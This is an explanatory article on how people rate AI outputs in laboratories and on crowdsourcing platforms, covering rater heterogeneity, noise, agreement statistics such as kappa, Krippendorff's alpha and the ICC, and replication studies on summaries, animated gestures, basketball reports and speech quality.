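# Crowdsourced and laboratory ratings of AI outputs: rater differences, noise, agreement and replicability

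## How do people rate AI outputs in a lab and on a crowdsourcing platform?

In human evaluation, people judge what an AI system produces, such as a translation, a summary, a chatbot's reply or a synthetic voice. Software can score text too, usually by comparing it with a human-written version, but its scores often don't match what readers think. In *Evaluation of Text Generation*, Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) therefore treat human judgement as the gold standard for almost every text-generation task. The people who judge are called raters, or annotators in many papers. Each output they judge, or each set of outputs they see together, is an item.

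In a laboratory study, raters come to a room, use the researchers' equipment and have a supervisor at hand. In crowdsourcing, researchers recruit paid raters through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific, and the raters work unsupervised on their own devices. Advocates of crowdsourcing say it provides larger and more varied groups of raters and evaluations that another team can rerun, while advocates of laboratory studies expect less noisy data and more agreement among raters.

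### From telephone laboratories to online platforms

Laboratory rating methods owe much to telephony. ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, codified them in *Methods for Subjective Determination of Transmission Quality* (1993). They included conversation tests, in which people talk over a circuit and give their opinion of it, and listening tests, in which people assign recordings to fixed quality categories. ITU-T's 1996 text of the same title, still in force, advises telephone administrations on running such tests "in their own laboratories". The five-point scale, whose average engineers call the mean opinion score, has since spread to many other uses, including rating text summaries.

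Developers of spoken dialogue systems, which talk with a user to complete a task, worked in much the same way. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2010 trial by Young and colleagues in which 36 people received instructions and scenarios and tried to complete a task by talking to the system. A supervisor was present to guide them. But a supervised room is not much like the places where people use these systems, and some teams went to real users instead. The organisers of the Spoken Dialogue Challenge redirected Pittsburgh's evening bus enquiries to the competing systems and asked callers for feedback at the end.

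Researchers began using paid online raters at about the same time. In 2010 Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Collection of User Judgments on Spoken Dialog System with Crowdsourcing*, put 11,000 transcripts of calls to a Pittsburgh bus-information system on MTurk, at five cents a transcript. Around 700 workers rated them in 45 days. The researchers considered inviting people to use a system and fill in a questionnaire slow, tedious and costly, and thought it yielded too few raters to represent the public. Unlike Young's participants, who had used the system themselves, the MTurk workers read a stranger's call and had to work out what the caller wanted. Online studies still use both arrangements. Deriu and colleagues describe crowd workers who chat with a system and then rate it, and others who see only a snippet of conversation and one reply.

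ITU-T later published a telephony standard for online tests, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2018). It presents these tests as a complement to laboratory work, not a replacement.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues (2020), in *Can we trust online crowdworkers?*, provide a small and complete example, though with video and not text. They had two neural networks that generate gestures for an animated figure from recorded speech. One network used both the sound and the meaning of the speech, the other only the sound. For each stretch of speech the researchers placed the two networks' videos side by side and asked in which one the character's movements were most human-like. A rater could pick the left video, the right video or a tie. (A strict forced choice would leave out the tie.)

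Each rater did five practice trials and then 21 real ones. Fifteen of the real trials showed pairs of videos drawn at random from a pool of 28, and six were attention checks. The 24 raters gave about 360 usable judgements, or roughly 13 per pair. The researchers coded a vote for one network as 1, a vote for the other as −1 and a tie as 0. The simplest summary is the mean, and the first network ranks higher if the mean is above zero. For their main comparison, Jonell and colleagues used a regression model, which also allows for differences between raters and between clips.

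Text evaluations more often use a scale. In a German experiment reported in *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization* (Iskender, Polzehl and Möller, 2021), raters scored summaries on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". If three raters give a summary 2, 2 and 1, its score is the average, 1.67. A system's score is the average over all its summaries, and these scores determine how the systems rank.

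Raters can score outputs one at a time or choose between two, and neither format is better for every purpose. Celikyilmaz and colleagues point out that raters who score outputs one at a time can be inconsistent. Choosing between two outputs has produced higher agreement in some cases, but it doesn't show whether either output is good, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems (ten systems make 45 pairs). In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) found that papers from two 2018 conferences used five-point scales most often, followed by preference judgements. The evaluations were typically small, with a median of four raters and 100 items.

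### What changes between the room and the platform

Iskender and colleagues gave the same 50 summaries of customer-service forum posts to crowd workers, laboratory participants and two experts. All three groups answered the same nine questions through the same web interface, but most other conditions differed.

| | Crowd | Laboratory | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of raters | Crowdee, an online platform | Local participant pool | Two master's students in linguistics |
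| Entry requirement | German test and a trial rating task | Native German | Training in linguistics |
| Help with the task | On-screen instructions | Extra written instructions, and an instructor to answer questions | On-screen instructions, then meetings to discuss disagreements |
| Pay | €1.20 per summary | €15 an hour | €30 an hour |
| Raters per summary | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| Raters in all | 46 | 71 | 2 |
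| Average age | About 42 | 29 | 26.5 |

Crowd workers had to pass a trial task to take part. They rated four summaries that linguists had already scored, and lost points for each step between their rating and the linguists' score. Of the 150 who tried, 98 passed. Laboratory participants took no such test, so the researchers had selected the crowd workers for skill at the task and the laboratory participants only for being native German speakers.

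Crowd workers took a little over four minutes per summary, so the pay came to about €17 an hour, more than the laboratory paid. But crowdsourcing was quicker. The crowd finished each batch of tasks within a day, whereas the laboratory sessions were spread over 51 days.

Laboratory and online raters are usually different kinds of people. Jonell and colleagues recruited their laboratory participants through Facebook. All of them lived in Stockholm, and all used the same laptop in the same room with a researcher present. Each received a cinema ticket worth about $9.40. Online raters were paid the same value in money, more than half of it as a bonus for passing attention checks. The researchers could match Prolific raters to the laboratory group on age, gender, education and employment. They could not do this on MTurk, where raters averaged 41 years of age, compared with 28 in the other two groups.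 MTurk raters also had to be in the United States and have at least 10,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate, so they were experienced online workers, which the Facebook recruits were not necessarily.

### Setting, expertise and number of raters

Discussions of "crowd versus expert" tend to conflate three separate choices: where the raters work, what they know, and how many of them judge each item. Van der Lee and colleagues sort evaluations into "expert-focused" designs, with one to four experts, and "reader-focused" designs, with 10 to 60 readers. These categories fit what researchers do, but the number of raters doesn't have to depend on their expertise. A study could have fifty professional translators rate online or three undergraduates rate in a laboratory. Iskender's experts entered their first scores separately on the crowdsourcing platform.

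In 2010 Gillick and Liu ran what Iskender and colleagues describe as the first crowdsourced evaluation of summaries. The crowd's scores did not correlate with those of experts, and Gillick and Liu concluded that crowd workers cannot judge summary quality. But they did not report how many workers rated each summary. If only two or three did, the mismatch might come from lack of expertise, from carelessness, or from averaging over too few people, and we can't tell which from the result.

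A 2015 speech study by Byun, Halpin and Szeredi compared experts in a laboratory with MTurk workers, so the groups differed in both setting and expertise. Jonell and colleagues, who discuss that study as the closest to their own, used only lay raters, 24 in each group. Their comparison is much closer to a test of setting alone, though the age gap on MTurk is its main flaw.

### Heterogeneity, noise, agreement and replicability

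Raters may differ because of heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences in their background, standards or taste. In the bus-information transcripts, for example, callers sometimes asked for something the system had no data on. Some of Yang and colleagues' workers counted such a call as a success, since the fault lay in the database and not in the system's abilities. Others counted it as a failure, because the caller never got the information. Both readings are sensible, and the researchers accepted both.

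Noise is variation in ratings that doesn't reflect a rater's stable view. It can come from slips, guesses, distraction or fraud. Yang and colleagues rejected any rating submitted in under 15 seconds, and they rejected the work of people who gave identical answers across many transcripts. A single odd score is harder to classify because it could be a slip or a minority opinion. Showing the rater the same item again helps, since someone with a settled standard is more likely to repeat the judgement than someone who is guessing.

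Agreement between raters, or inter-annotator agreement, is how far different people give the same item the same judgement. Iskender's two experts, working separately, gave the same overall-quality score to 54% of the 50 summaries. (Researchers usually correct such figures for matches expected by chance.) After meeting to discuss their differences, the experts agreed on 82% of the same summaries. Iskender and colleagues warn that such meetings push ratings together, so high agreement can come from the procedure as well as from clear items or skilled raters.

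A result is replicable if a rerun with new raters supports the same conclusion. Many papers call this reproducibility. The gesture experiment was a rerun of an MTurk experiment in which 79% of participants had dropped out or failed most of the attention checks. Jonell and colleagues paid about three times as much per hour and made the checks more explicit, and no one failed more than one of them. The preferences in all three groups were still consistent with the original result.

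Raters can often disagree with one another and still produce a result that replicates, and much of the argument over crowdsourcing depends on this distinction. Suppose that on every item 70% of people prefer system A to system B. Two raters picked at random will then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), not much more than the 50% expected from random answers. Yet almost any new group of 100 people would prefer A overall. The low agreement is a problem for a researcher who needs a trustworthy label for each item, but it may matter very little to one who wants to know which system people prefer.

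### Who rates now

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest count of current annotation practice in language research. The team used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 human annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. People evaluated model outputs in a little over half of the tasks and helped build datasets in most of the rest. The shares in the last column come from adding the counts for the two periods.

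| Who did the rating | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other named groups (students, experts, assistants, colleagues) | 32.2% | 53.1% | 47.1% |
| Crowd workers | 46.7% | 25.0% | 31.3% |
| Not reported | 13.1% | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| The paper's own authors | 6.7% | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| A mixture | 1.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

Crowdsourcing went from the most common source of raters to a clear second. Over the same years, the share of tasks with highly expert raters rose from 19% to 37%. The categories record where researchers found their raters, not where the raters worked, so these figures don't show a return to the laboratory. A hired student, for example, may work at home.

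The exact percentages are also uncertain. On recruitment, the model's labels matched those in a human-checked sample only 59% of the time, and two human readers agreed with each other only 66% of the time, largely because papers describe recruitment vaguely. The search terms used to select the papers included "crowdsourcing", "MTurk" and "Prolific", which if anything should inflate the crowd's share. Despite these problems, I expect the direction of the change is right, because a fall from 47% to 25% is large.

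Papers often omit basic facts about raters. They reported some training of raters for 19% of tasks, language proficiency for 24%, age for about 5% and gender for about 6%. They did not state the number of raters per item for 35% of tasks and did not mention pay for 44%. Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that used them to build datasets, and the gap persisted throughout the eight years.

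## What does an agreement score measure?

Papers also often leave out agreement scores. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, examined 135 papers with human evaluations from specialist conferences on text generation, and only 24 reported how far the raters agreed. Those 24 used at least seven measures, which can give very different values for the same ratings. The four that readers mostly need to know are raw agreement, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation.

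### From raw agreement to the intraclass correlation

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. With more raters, researchers usually count pairs. If five raters split three to two on an item, four of the ten possible pairs match, so the item scores 0.4. Counting only unanimous items is much stricter. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each reply from a model, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the replies. Pairwise agreement can be much higher than that. On a yes/no question, five people who each give the more common answer 76% of the time would also be unanimous on about a quarter of items, but any two of them would match on 64%.

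Raw agreement also depends on how many answers are available. As Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out, two people who guess at random will match on half of the items if there are two categories, but on only a third if there are three. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

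In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests, and they match on 70. One rater labels 40 as statements and the other labels 30 as statements. If they had chosen at random at those rates, they would have matched on 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 54% of the items. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or 0.35, so the raters achieved about a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

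Cohen estimated chance agreement from how often each rater used each label. Scott's version, which Fleiss extended to larger groups and also called kappa, pools all the raters' answers first. The two methods can give different scores. In *The Kappa Statistic*, Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) give an example in which two raters match on 65 of 100 items, but one uses the first label 75 times and the other only 40 times. Cohen's kappa is 0.42 and the pooled version is 0.27, because Cohen's formula gives a lower estimate of chance agreement when raters use the labels so differently. Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled version for judging whether new raters would produce the same labels. It also suits crowdsourcing, where different workers often rate different items.

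Kappa treats all mismatches as equally bad, so a 4 against a 5 counts the same as a 1 against a 5. (A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses.) Krippendorff's alpha starts from the size of the disagreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, the disagreement between two ratings is usually the square of their difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when each crowd worker sees only a few items. For unordered categories, it almost equals pooled kappa. Researchers have to choose how to measure the distance between answers, and different choices produce different alphas from the same data.

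The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items, as James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*. For single ratings, where every rater scores every item, a common form is:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Rater variance arises when some raters are harsher than others, and residual variance is everything left over. Some versions of the ICC leave out rater variance because they measure only whether raters are consistent, not whether they give the same scores. Others measure the reliability of the average score from several raters and give higher values, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

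| Measure | Data it suits | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Categories | No judgements match | All judgements match |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters sorting the same items into categories | Matches are as common as chance predicts | All judgements match |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, categories or scales, gaps allowed | Disagreement is as large as chance predicts | No disagreement |
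| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | None of the variation comes from the items | All of the variation comes from the items |

Kappa and alpha can also fall below zero, when raters match less often than chance predicts.

In the ICC formula, agreement depends on the items as well as the raters. If the item variance is 4 and the other two variances add up to 1, the ICC is 0.80. If the items are closer in quality, so that their variance is only 1, the same raters working just as carefully get 0.50. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that raters agreed less when they compared six systems, several of them similar in quality, than when they compared three that were clearly good, middling and poor. Evaluations of closely matched systems are therefore likely to show low agreement.

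### When nearly every answer is the same

Suppose two raters answer yes or no to 100 items and match on 90 of them. In the ten disagreements, each rater says yes five times. If the matches are 45 yeses and 45 noes, each rater has said yes 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. If all 90 matches are yeses, each rater has said yes 95 times, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and kappa is about −0.05.

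Di Eugenio and Glass, who devised this pair of examples, would like to conclude that the raters agree substantially in both, and they treat the drop in kappa as a problem with the measure. Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. In the skewed case, each rater said no to five items, but the two never said no to the same item. Two people who said yes to almost everything without reading it would produce much the same numbers. Raters show that they can tell the categories apart only if they agree about the rare one. When one answer is rare, kappa is close to the share of one rater's rare answers that the other rater also gave, which is zero here.

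Artstein and Poesio have the better argument if individual answers matter. If "no" means that a chatbot's reply is dangerous, for example, the two raters never flagged the same reply. But each rater judged 95% of the replies safe, so a researcher who wanted only the overall rate might be satisfied with the ratings.

Several recent papers blame a low kappa on skewed answers, some with better reason than others. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) had native speakers judge whether translations met particular criteria, and they said yes about 80% of the time. Raters of the Indonesian translations matched on 70% of items, but kappa was only 0.09. The paper calls the raw agreement reasonable and attributes the low kappa to the skew. But the low kappa is a fair description of these ratings, because by the paper's own estimate, chance alone would produce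 matches on about 67% of items. If both raters say yes 79% of the time and match on 70% of items, then when one says no, the other also says no only about 29% of the time, compared with 21% by chance.

The excuse is more convincing when raters rarely disagree. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and in one of them the raters initially agreed on 49 of 50 items. Alongside raw agreement, the paper reports Gwet's AC1 and PABAK. AC1 estimates chance agreement in a way that skew affects less. For yes/no questions, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one. It is 0.80 in both versions of the 90-out-of-100 example, so on its own it doesn't show the difference between them. Di Eugenio and Glass suggest reporting PABAK next to kappa, so that a gap between the two alerts readers to the skew.

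Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, can also be low when raters' scores are close. On one rating scale in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates the extraction of legal reasoning, raters matched exactly on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than a point, but weighted kappa was −0.11. In the same paper, a count whose values were well spread out had a weighted kappa of around 0.9.

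### "Moderate", "substantial" and other labels

Papers often describe kappa values in words. The best-known scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values up to 0.2 "slight", up to 0.4 "fair", up to 0.6 "moderate", up to 0.8 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff's 1980 scale is much stricter. Researchers who follow it discard data below 0.67, which includes a kappa of 0.65 that Landis and Koch would call substantial, and draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.67 and 0.8.

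These bands are conventions that nobody derived from the consequences of using the data, and Artstein and Poesio call deciding what level is adequate "little more than a black art". Krippendorff offered the 0.67 boundary cautiously, and he later described even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard". *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) treats 0.70 as the conventional minimum for a five-level scale, while James reports 0.75 as a common standard for the ICC. The choice of formula can also determine whether ratings pass. In another of Di Eugenio and Glass's examples, the same ratings give a Cohen's kappa of 0.672, just above Krippendorff's lower threshold, and a pooled kappa of 0.663, just below it.

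### Why a stable result doesn't need high agreement

A benchmark's average or ranking can be stable even when raters often disagree, as in the earlier example of a 70% preference, and even when kappa is 0. Suppose every rater, independently and on every item, prefers system A to system B with probability 0.6. Two raters will match on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the items. This is the agreement expected by chance when both raters choose A 60% of the time, so kappa is 0. But with 1,000 votes, A's win rate will be about 0.60, with a 95% margin of error of ±0.03.

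Kappa would also be 0 if everyone tossed a coin. It doesn't distinguish a real 60/40 preference from no preference, because it measures whether raters agree about which items favour A, and in this example no item favours A more than any other. Conversely, if raters agreed perfectly that A is better on half of the items and B on the other half, kappa would be 1 even though the systems were tied.

The margin of 0.03 depends on the votes being independent. If ten people cast 100 votes each and their tastes differ, the result for the wider public will be less certain. Working out how many raters an average needs is a separate calculation that requires more than pairwise agreement.

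Some benchmark builders now check agreement between averages. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three AI judges and three people scored the same items. The AI judges' average score correlated with the human average at 0.78. The paper describes this as at least as high as the agreement among the people, whose scores correlated at about 0.71 in pairs. The benchmark uses averages, so they are the right thing to check, but comparing these two figures makes the AI judges look better than they should. Averages tend to correlate more strongly than individual ratings because averaging removes some of the error. A fairer comparison with 0.71 is the correlation between individual AI judges and individual people, which was about 0.65.

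### High agreement for the wrong reasons

Raters can agree because they make the same mistake. Artstein and Poesio compare such raters to two witnesses who share a prejudice. Fluent writing is a likely source of shared mistakes, since people are more inclined to believe a statement that is easy to read. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, warn that raters may take a well-written answer to be a correct one. If all the raters do this with a wrong answer, they will agree on the wrong rating. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine used impression-based rating scales to judge whether a model's answers were factually correct and complete.

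AI judges can be consistent without being accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that a judge could give almost identical verdicts when it rated the same items again, with a reliability above 0.95, even though its verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers.

Researchers can also create agreement through the way they run a study. Godwin and Piwek had three raters discuss their criteria over three rounds, and agreement on one of the five criteria reached 0.94. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, point out that a different group might have reached different answers through discussion. (Iskender's experts also agreed more after they met.) For this reason Krippendorff requires raters to work independently, from written instructions fixed in advance. Long-standing colleagues are a problem even if they never discuss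 an item, because they may agree based on knowledge of the project's purpose that a new rater would not have.

Simplifying the question also raises agreement. Amidei and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Ng and others in which raters chose the meaning of a noun from a list. Merging similar meanings cut the average number per noun from 7.6 to four and raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.86. The merging may be sensible, but it means the raters are answering a less detailed question.

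### Should low agreement disqualify an evaluation?

Amidei and colleagues object to strict agreement thresholds largely because of their own attempts to reach one. For their 2018 work, they developed guidelines for rating questions about a passage of text. They repeatedly had people rate sample questions, discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines, but some differences remained. They also cite an experiment by Sampson and Babarczy in which two experts annotated English grammar using a 449-page manual and still disagreed. If people really differ over what is fluent or natural, better instructions won't make them agree. Amidei and colleagues also fear that insisting on agreement would push developers towards a narrower range of language than people use.

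In their 2019 survey, average scores were 0.40 for Cohen's kappa, 0.53 for Fleiss's kappa and 0.62 for alpha, so by Krippendorff's standard the field should discard most of its evaluations. They propose reporting a correlation alongside the agreement score, because a harsh rater and a lenient one may give different marks but rank the outputs in the same order. For 5,822 image descriptions that three experts rated from 1 to 4, Fleiss's kappa was only 0.52, but a rank correlation called gamma was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the same ones tended to give the higher marks.

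Those two measures exaggerate a real contrast. Fleiss's kappa treats near misses on a four-point scale as full disagreements, and gamma ignores ties, which are common on short scales. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that gamma tends to be higher than other correlations. A correlation would also fail to show the preference for A in the 60/40 example above. No item there favours A more than any other, so two raters' votes would have a correlation of zero across the items even though A is the clear favourite.

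Elangovan and colleagues, by contrast, treat low agreement as a warning of possible flaws in the study. The instructions may be vague, the task too hard, the raters unsuitable, the scale confusing or the sample too small. Even "Is there a dog in this image?" leaves raters unsure whether to count wolves, toy dogs and partly visible dogs. Elangovan and colleagues recommend that experts rate a sample independently, and that researchers revise the guidelines until agreement is reasonable. Artstein and Poesio likewise regard acceptable agreement as a basic requirement for labels, because the raters are in effect the measuring instrument. Van der Lee and colleagues, who accept much of the case against strict thresholds, warn that low agreement can mean that results won't extend to a wider group of readers. This is a serious concern when a study has only four raters, as is typical.

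The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Amidei and colleagues still want papers to report agreement, and say that without some check on reliability there is no solid reason to accept a result. The sides differ over what to do with a low score, and how the ratings will be used seems to matter more than the threshold. A kappa of 0.3 is a good reason to reject labels for single items, but not to reject a comparison of two systems with enough independent raters. Researchers should still find out whether bad instructions or real differences of opinion caused the low score. In a later handbook chapter, Artstein similarly argues for using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, not just to accept or reject an annotation scheme.

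For comparisons between systems, a more direct test is to replace the raters and see whether the conclusion holds. James describes a 2021 proposal by Wong and colleagues to use replication as the standard instead of universal cut-offs. In a small example from *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, the two annotators never reached the 0.70 threshold on the five-level scale. One annotator was a language model, and replacing it with a person produced the same main finding of eleven corrections in one condition and none in the control.

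## What happens when the same rating task is run in both settings?

Giving the same items to a laboratory group and an online group is the most direct way to find out how much the setting matters. Few teams have done this with AI outputs, and very few with text. Such a comparison can show whether the two groups give the same average scores and whether laboratory raters agree with one another more than online raters do.

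### Summaries of forum posts

The main comparison on text is the German summary experiment by Iskender and colleagues. Raters answered nine questions. One was about overall quality, and five were about the writing (grammar, repetition, clear references, focus and structure). The other three asked how useful the summary was, how useful the original forum posts were, and how informative the summary was.

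On eight of the nine questions, the crowd's average scores correlated very strongly with the laboratory's (about 0.8 or more). The exception was the usefulness of the original posts. The crowd was not very consistent on that question, as the average scores from two random halves of the crowd correlated at only 0.63, compared with 0.87 for overall quality. The weaker match with the laboratory may therefore have little to do with the setting.

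The two groups also used the scale in much the same way. Across nine tests at the 5% level, their scores differed significantly only on how informative the summary was. A single false positive would not be surprising, since the chance of at least one in nine tests would be 37% if the tests were independent. Iskender and colleagues conclude that the environment does not have a significant effect on ratings.

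That goes a little further than the design supports. Only the crowd workers had to pass the trial task, so the experiment compares a screened crowd with an unscreened laboratory group and doesn't isolate the effect of the setting. If working at home adds noise and screening removes it, the two effects could cancel out and produce these results. This may not matter much to a researcher deciding where to run a study, because they can screen crowd workers too.

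The choice of summaries also made a close match more likely. Iskender and colleagues wanted to cover the full range of quality, so they took five summaries from each of ten bands, from very poor to very good. A wider range of quality raises correlations for the same reason that it raises the ICC, so the match might have been weaker for summaries of similar quality.

Other crowd workers, rather than a machine, had made all 50 summaries by copying three to five sentences from the posts. The researchers also ran a summarising algorithm called TextRank on the same posts, but only crowd workers and the two experts rated its summaries. The crowd scored them significantly lower than the experts did on five of the nine questions, and some workers complained that the text was "robotic". Laboratory participants might have reacted the same way if they had seen these summaries.

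On the original 50, the two lay groups' ratings correlated more with each other than with the experts' ratings. The experts gave significantly higher scores than the laboratory participants on seven questions, but differed significantly from the crowd on only one. The crowd's scores may have been closer to the experts' because the trial task favoured workers who scored like linguists.

The experts' ratings can't be treated as the right answers, because the two experts agreed little when they worked separately. Their kappa was 0.228 for overall quality and below 0.1 on four of the nine questions. Kappa for overall quality rose to 0.637 only after they met to discuss their disagreements, which neither the crowd nor the laboratory group had the chance to do.

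The crowd was the smaller group in this experiment, although crowdsourcing is supposed to provide more raters. Crowd workers rated an average of 26 summaries each, compared with 17 in the laboratory. Crowdsourcing was only slightly cheaper, at €1.20 per summary against €1.25 in the laboratory, where participants were paid €15 an hour and rated about 12 summaries an hour. The laboratory figure excludes the room and the instructor's time. At 12 summaries each, the 71 laboratory participants would have produced only 852 of the 1,200 ratings, so some of them presumably stayed longer or came back.

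### Animated gestures

Before running their gesture experiment, Jonell and colleagues registered predictions that laboratory participants would have different preferences from online raters, pass more attention checks, and agree more with one another. With 24 people in each of the three groups, the data supported none of these predictions.

The test for a difference between the groups' preferences for the two gesture systems gave a p-value of 0.77. If the groups had identical preferences, chance would produce differences at least this large about 77% of the time. The confidence intervals for the groups' agreement scores also overlapped, and people in all three groups spent about the same time on each pair of videos. However, laboratory participants wrote longer comments at the end, which may mean that they were more engaged.

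Some of the attention checks contained a written or spoken instruction to report the video as broken, and 69 of the 72 raters passed all of these. The three who missed one were all in the laboratory, with a researcher in the room. A subtler check showed the same video twice, so the correct answer was a tie. Thirty-two of the 72 raters got at least one of these wrong. The groups did not differ significantly, so supervision evidently didn't stop people from seeing differences between identical videos.

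The groups may still differ despite the finding of "no significant difference", because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. Each group gave about 360 votes. If we ignore ties and suppose opinion is evenly divided, the 95% margin of error on the gap between two groups' win rates is about 7 percentage points. But each person cast about 15 votes, and one person's votes tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 14 × 0.1), or 1.55, to about 11 points. If one group preferred a system 60% of the time and another 50%, the experiment might well miss the difference.

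To demonstrate equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. With a limit of 5 points and the assumptions above, they would need more than 120 people per group, about five times as many as took part. Jonell and colleagues report a statistical power of 0.95, but power is the chance of detecting a difference of a particular size, and they don't say what size they assumed.

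The online raters were also unusually well paid, at about $28 an hour. The results therefore apply to well-paid crowds with clear attention checks, and may not apply to the lower-paid crowds that many studies use.

The three groups had quite different backgrounds. The laboratory group included 16 nationalities, the Prolific group 12 and the MTurk group only three. Almost everyone in the laboratory and on Prolific had a degree, compared with 58% on MTurk. Two-thirds of the laboratory participants were students, while none of the MTurk workers were. It is somewhat reassuring that such different people gave similar answers, although the margin of error above applies here too.

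### Counting facts in basketball reports

A replication of a text evaluation found a much larger gap between crowd workers and other raters, though the other raters were not in a laboratory. Watson and Gkatzia (2023), in *Unveiling NLG Human-Evaluation Reproducibility*, repeated an MTurk study by Puduppully and Lapata. Participants checked short reports of basketball games against tables of match statistics and counted the supported and contradicted facts in each report. Four text-generation systems produced reports, and human-written reports served as a reference.

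Watson and Gkatzia first reran the study on MTurk, with the same interface and instructions. They then gave a small part of the study to 17 colleagues and students with experience in AI, who opened the task as a file and emailed back their answers. The agreement scores for the original study and the group of 17 also include ratings of some baseball reports.

| | Original study, MTurk | Rerun, MTurk | Local group |
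|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 131 | 167 | 17 |
| Participants per report | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, supported facts | 0.44 | −0.12 | 0.65 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, contradicted facts | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Contradicted facts found per human-written basketball report | 0.07 | 1.5 | 0.06 |

Watson and Gkatzia consider the local group's results more robust because its members agreed more. None of them failed an attention check, whereas the researchers had to replace 121 responses in the MTurk rerun. But this isn't good evidence that laboratories produce better ratings, because the local participants were unsupervised, as crowd workers are. They differed from the crowd workers in their education, their connection to the researchers and the fact that they weren't working for money. The two MTurk groups also differed more from each other than the local group differed from the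 original one, so it makes little sense to treat "the crowd" as having one level of quality.

The study also shows that raters who agree more with each other don't always come closer to the original ranking. The rerun crowd agreed less than chance would predict on the number of supported facts. Yet on average it found the most supported facts in reports from a simple template system and the fewest in the human-written ones, just as the original crowd had. The local group, despite its high agreement, put the human-written reports first and the template system fourth out of five. But it read only two basketball reports from each source, so its ranking depended heavily on which games came up, and Watson and Gkatzia warn against using that ranking to judge the systems.

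Averaging did not correct the count of contradicted facts. The original crowd and the local group found almost none in the human-written reports, but the rerun crowd found one and a half per report. A count can't be negative, so when the true number is close to zero, careless counting raises the average, and adding more careless raters won't lower it. The rerun crowd found between 1.4 and 1.9 contradictions per report for every source. As a result, the rerun did not reproduce the original finding that two of the systems contradicted the table significantly more often than the system Puduppully and Lapata had proposed.

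Some of the trouble came from the task. According to the instructions, participants needed no knowledge of the sport, but many disagreed, and some weren't sure what counted as a fact. The researchers' colleagues may have been better at guessing what the instructions meant.

*The Lab vs The Crowd* (Lopes, Chiyah Garcia and Hastie, 2020) found a clearer advantage for the laboratory, but for collecting conversations rather than rating them. The study trained a dialogue model on conversations about an emergency on an offshore energy platform. With 63 laboratory conversations, the model predicted the next step correctly about 66% of the time, and it needed 147 conversations from MTurk to reach 65%. In the laboratory, though, one of the researchers played the emergency assistant every time, and participants spoke instead of typing. A single practised assistant is more predictable than dozens of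 new ones, so the result is weak evidence of how well people judge outputs in either setting.

### Tests of speech quality

The most thorough comparisons come from speech. Listeners can score recordings on the same five-point scale under both P.800, ITU-T's laboratory standard, and P.808, its online standard. *Towards speech quality assessment using a crowdsourcing approach* (Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues, 2020) used three sets of recordings that laboratories had already tested under P.800. Three teams repeated the tests online under P.808. The recordings were of transmitted speech, not AI output. Each "condition" was a type of damage to the signal, such as heavy compression or lost data, and its score was averaged over many recordings and listeners.

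| Speech and online platform | Conditions | Laboratory listeners | Online listeners | Rank correlation of average scores | Conditions more than half a point apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British English, MTurk | 48 | 32 | 68 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Swiss-accented German, Clickworker | 50 | 24 | 64 | 0.89 | 6 |
| American English, Microworkers | 72 | 32 | 144 | 0.93 | 9 |

The half-point gaps in the last column remain after the researchers corrected for overall differences in how the groups used the scale. This correction was large for MTurk, where workers gave higher scores than the laboratory listeners, by about half a point for good recordings. Such a shift hardly affects a ranking, but it would mislead anyone who compared an online score with a laboratory score from another study.

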